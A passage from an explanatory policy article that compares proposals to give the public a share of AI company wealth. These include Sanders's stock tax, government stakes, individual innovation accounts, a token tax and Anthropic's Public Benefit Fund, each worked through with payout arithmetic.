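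A victory in court could also make the public's shares less safe. If the courts let Congress take half of a company's stock from its private owners as a tax, a later Congress could use the same power to take shares from people's personal accounts. Voters would probably resist that more strongly than a tax on founders, but people would again be relying on politics, which ownership was supposed to avoid.

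### Owner and regulator at once

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that government directors would create perverse incentives in the boardroom and slow the development of new products. That is likely to some extent, since under the bill the directors would have to pursue goals that can reduce profits. People who think AI is advancing too fast would count slower development in the bill's favour.

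I worry more about the opposite danger, that a government that depends on AI profits may regulate AI too little. If a safety rule delayed a new generation of models and cut the companies' value by 10%, it would also cut everyone's dividend by about $100 a year, and the companies would certainly tell voters so. Avi-Yonah quotes two former officials, Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who raised a similar question about the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. They asked whether policymakers would set chip strategy "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders".

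Norway's fund mostly avoids this problem because it owns small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, which Norway does not regulate. An American fund that owned half of a few dozen American companies would be much more exposed to it, although its commissioners, unlike ordinary shareholders, would have a legal duty to promote public safety.

Avi-Yonah adds that voters might blame the government for any serious harm from a company it partly owned. He still thinks the main reason to hold AI shares is control, and for that he would prefer a golden share, which lets its holder veto major decisions. The federal government got one in U.S. Steel as a condition of allowing a Japanese company to buy the steelmaker. With a golden share, the government could block a dangerous decision without making politicians dependent on the companies' profits, but the share wouldn't provide people with any income.

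### Stakes of one to five per cent

Trump has also said he likes the idea of giving the public a share of AI companies. According to Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan*, he told reporters that it would make Americans partners in the companies and "make 'em rich". People in the industry have discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. The table applies those percentages to the companies in Sanders's bill, using his valuation and a 5% yearly payout.

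| Public stake | Value of the fund | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $140 billion | $21 |
| 5% | $700 billion | $103 |
| 50% | $7 trillion | $1,029 |

A 5% public stake in the AI companies would pay each person $12,000 a year only if the companies grew to more than 100 times their present value.

OpenAI did much to promote the idea. In April it proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. It has since reportedly suggested that it and other leading AI companies could each give the government a stake of up to 5%. Mint reports that technology leaders and Trump's officials hope sharing profits will make AI more popular. The companies' owners would also give up at most 5%, rather than the 50% Sanders wants to take.

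The Congressional Research Service said the administration had published no details by July. Officials had discussed creating a sovereign wealth fund or putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, according to a Semafor report relayed in eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Trump Accounts are investment accounts for children, and the government deposits $1,000 for each American born from 2025 through 2028. About 14 million children will qualify. If they alone received the whole $700 billion stake, each would get nearly $50,000, and unemployed adults would get nothing.

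In 2026 Britain launched a much smaller fund, of £500 million or about £7 per person, to invest in AI start-ups and reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. Its purpose is not to pay people an income.

### Accounts for adults

In October, the technology investor Cannon (2026) proposed giving adults accounts too. In *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, she suggests putting $1,000 or $5,000 for each person into a fund that tracks a technology-heavy index such as the Nasdaq-100. A private manager would invest the money under government supervision, and people could cash out their gains at set times, perhaps every couple of years. Cannon prefers individual accounts because she thinks governments are bad at picking stocks, but an index fund does not require picking stocks, so a government could hold one just as easily.

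The plan would buy shares at market prices, so the money would go to the present shareholders. Giving every adult $1,000 would cost about $270 billion, and limiting the accounts to households with less than $500,000 in wealth would reduce this to $190 billion. Cannon would start with donations from people and foundations that have profited from AI. A $5 billion pilot could open a million accounts of $5,000 each.

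Cannon's example of what people might gain uses an exceptional decade. The Nasdaq-100 returned 21% a year over the past ten years, which would have turned $5,000 into about $33,600. At 7% a year, it would have become about $9,800. A person who wanted $12,000 a year from a 5% payout would need $240,000. With no withdrawals, an account that started with $5,000 would take about 20 years to reach that amount at 21% a year, or 57 years at 7%. Cannon expects people to use the money to retrain or start a business, and does not claim that the accounts would replace a lost job.

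She also suggests reserving the money for workers in industries that AI disrupts. In one version, workers would qualify if unemployment in their industry reached one and a half times its average over the previous ten years. A sudden jump from 4% to 6.5% would meet that test. A steady rise of 0.3 points a year, from 4% to 10% over two decades, would never meet it, because the average would rise too. Imas worries most about slow losses like these. Workers who did qualify might also need to sell their shares at once to pay their bills, before the shares had time to grow in value.

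### Taxing what the machines sell

A tax on tokens would raise cash without anyone having to value or sell shares. AI companies measure the use of their models in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often less than a word, and they usually charge by the token. In a 2025 interview, Amodei suggested that about 3% of the revenue from the use of AI models might go to the government for redistribution.

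At that rate, paying every American $1,000 a year would take more than $11 trillion of AI revenue, about a third of American GDP. If AI companies took in $100 billion, the tax would raise only about $9 per person. A higher rate would raise more, but companies would pass part of it on through higher prices to their customers, including people who use AI to do their jobs.

A tax set as a fixed charge per token would become a larger share of the price as tokens got cheaper, and companies could avoid some of it by designing models that used fewer tokens. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid both problems. Neither version would reach an AI company that stopped selling access to its models and used them to run its own factories or invest its own money. A public stake in that company would still earn something, and its shares might be worth more than ever.

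### Anthropic's own fund

On 18 October 2026, while preparing to sell shares on the stock market, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The money might go to non-profit organisations, to programmes that deal with AI's effects on jobs, or directly to "specific populations", in the words of a company post quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

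AP reported in June that investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. At that valuation, the 5% was worth about $48 billion, or $142 for each American. Paying out 5% of the fund each year would give each person about $7. The fund could substantially help a small group, such as workers in one town who had lost their jobs, but could not support a country.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, a Reuters report, says the fund could receive another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic had not yet disclosed. The fund's final stake would depend on how the company defines each 50% rise. If each step is 50% of the baseline, a company worth ten times the baseline would have passed 18 steps, and the fund would own 41%. If each step is 50% above the one before, the company would have passed five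 steps, and the fund would own 15%. In either case, the board could decide not to add any shares.

The board's power goes further than that, because the fund will be a limited liability company owned by Anthropic. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a company's shares generally carry no vote when its own subsidiary holds them. The fund would therefore give the public a possible source of money but no influence over Anthropic, which places it with charity in Trammell and Ho's ranking.

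Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh certain wider interests against profit. Delaware lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue directors for failing to do so, which means a laid-off translator who had hoped for a payment could not sue. New shareholders might press for smaller gifts. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how the fund will work, and the rules could still give outsiders some say.

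Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public". That would take the decision away from Anthropic's board, but somebody would first have to decide who counts as the public. If the shares were divided among the world's 8 billion people, each person would get about $6 worth.

### Who could stop the payments

| Plan | Who gives up the money | Who would own the shares | What starts the payments | Who could stop them |
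|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Shareholders of AI companies, by law | The federal government | A yearly vote in Congress | Congress |
| OpenAI's suggestion of up to 5% | Shareholders of AI companies, by agreement | The federal government | Undecided | Probably Congress |
| Cannon's accounts | Donors or taxpayers | Each person | A deposit, perhaps after unemployment rises | Nobody, short of taxing or seizing the accounts |
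| A tax on AI revenue | AI companies and their customers | Nobody new | A law | Congress |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's shareholders | Anthropic | A decision by the company | The company |

People would have the firmest claim to the money in Cannon's accounts, but the accounts are far too small to live on. Sanders's fund would be much larger, but Congress could withhold the money in any year. A different law could combine the two by collecting the shares as Sanders proposes and dividing them among personal accounts. Each person would then own about $20,600 worth of AI shares, and Congress would not vote each year on whether people received the dividends. Congress would probably have to forbid people to sell their shares, or many of them would soon return to the rich. It could also let a commission vote the shares on everyone's behalf, so that the public kept its influence over the companies.

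Public opinion may not be the main obstacle. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) reports that nearly seven in ten Americans support requiring some form of transfer from AI companies. But according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to introduce it again.

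Sanders's 50% tax, paid in stock, would take half of the companies however valuable they had become, so waiting would cost the public less than under a plan that buys shares. But if the companies became ten times as valuable, their owners would have ten times as much to lose and more money to fight the tax.
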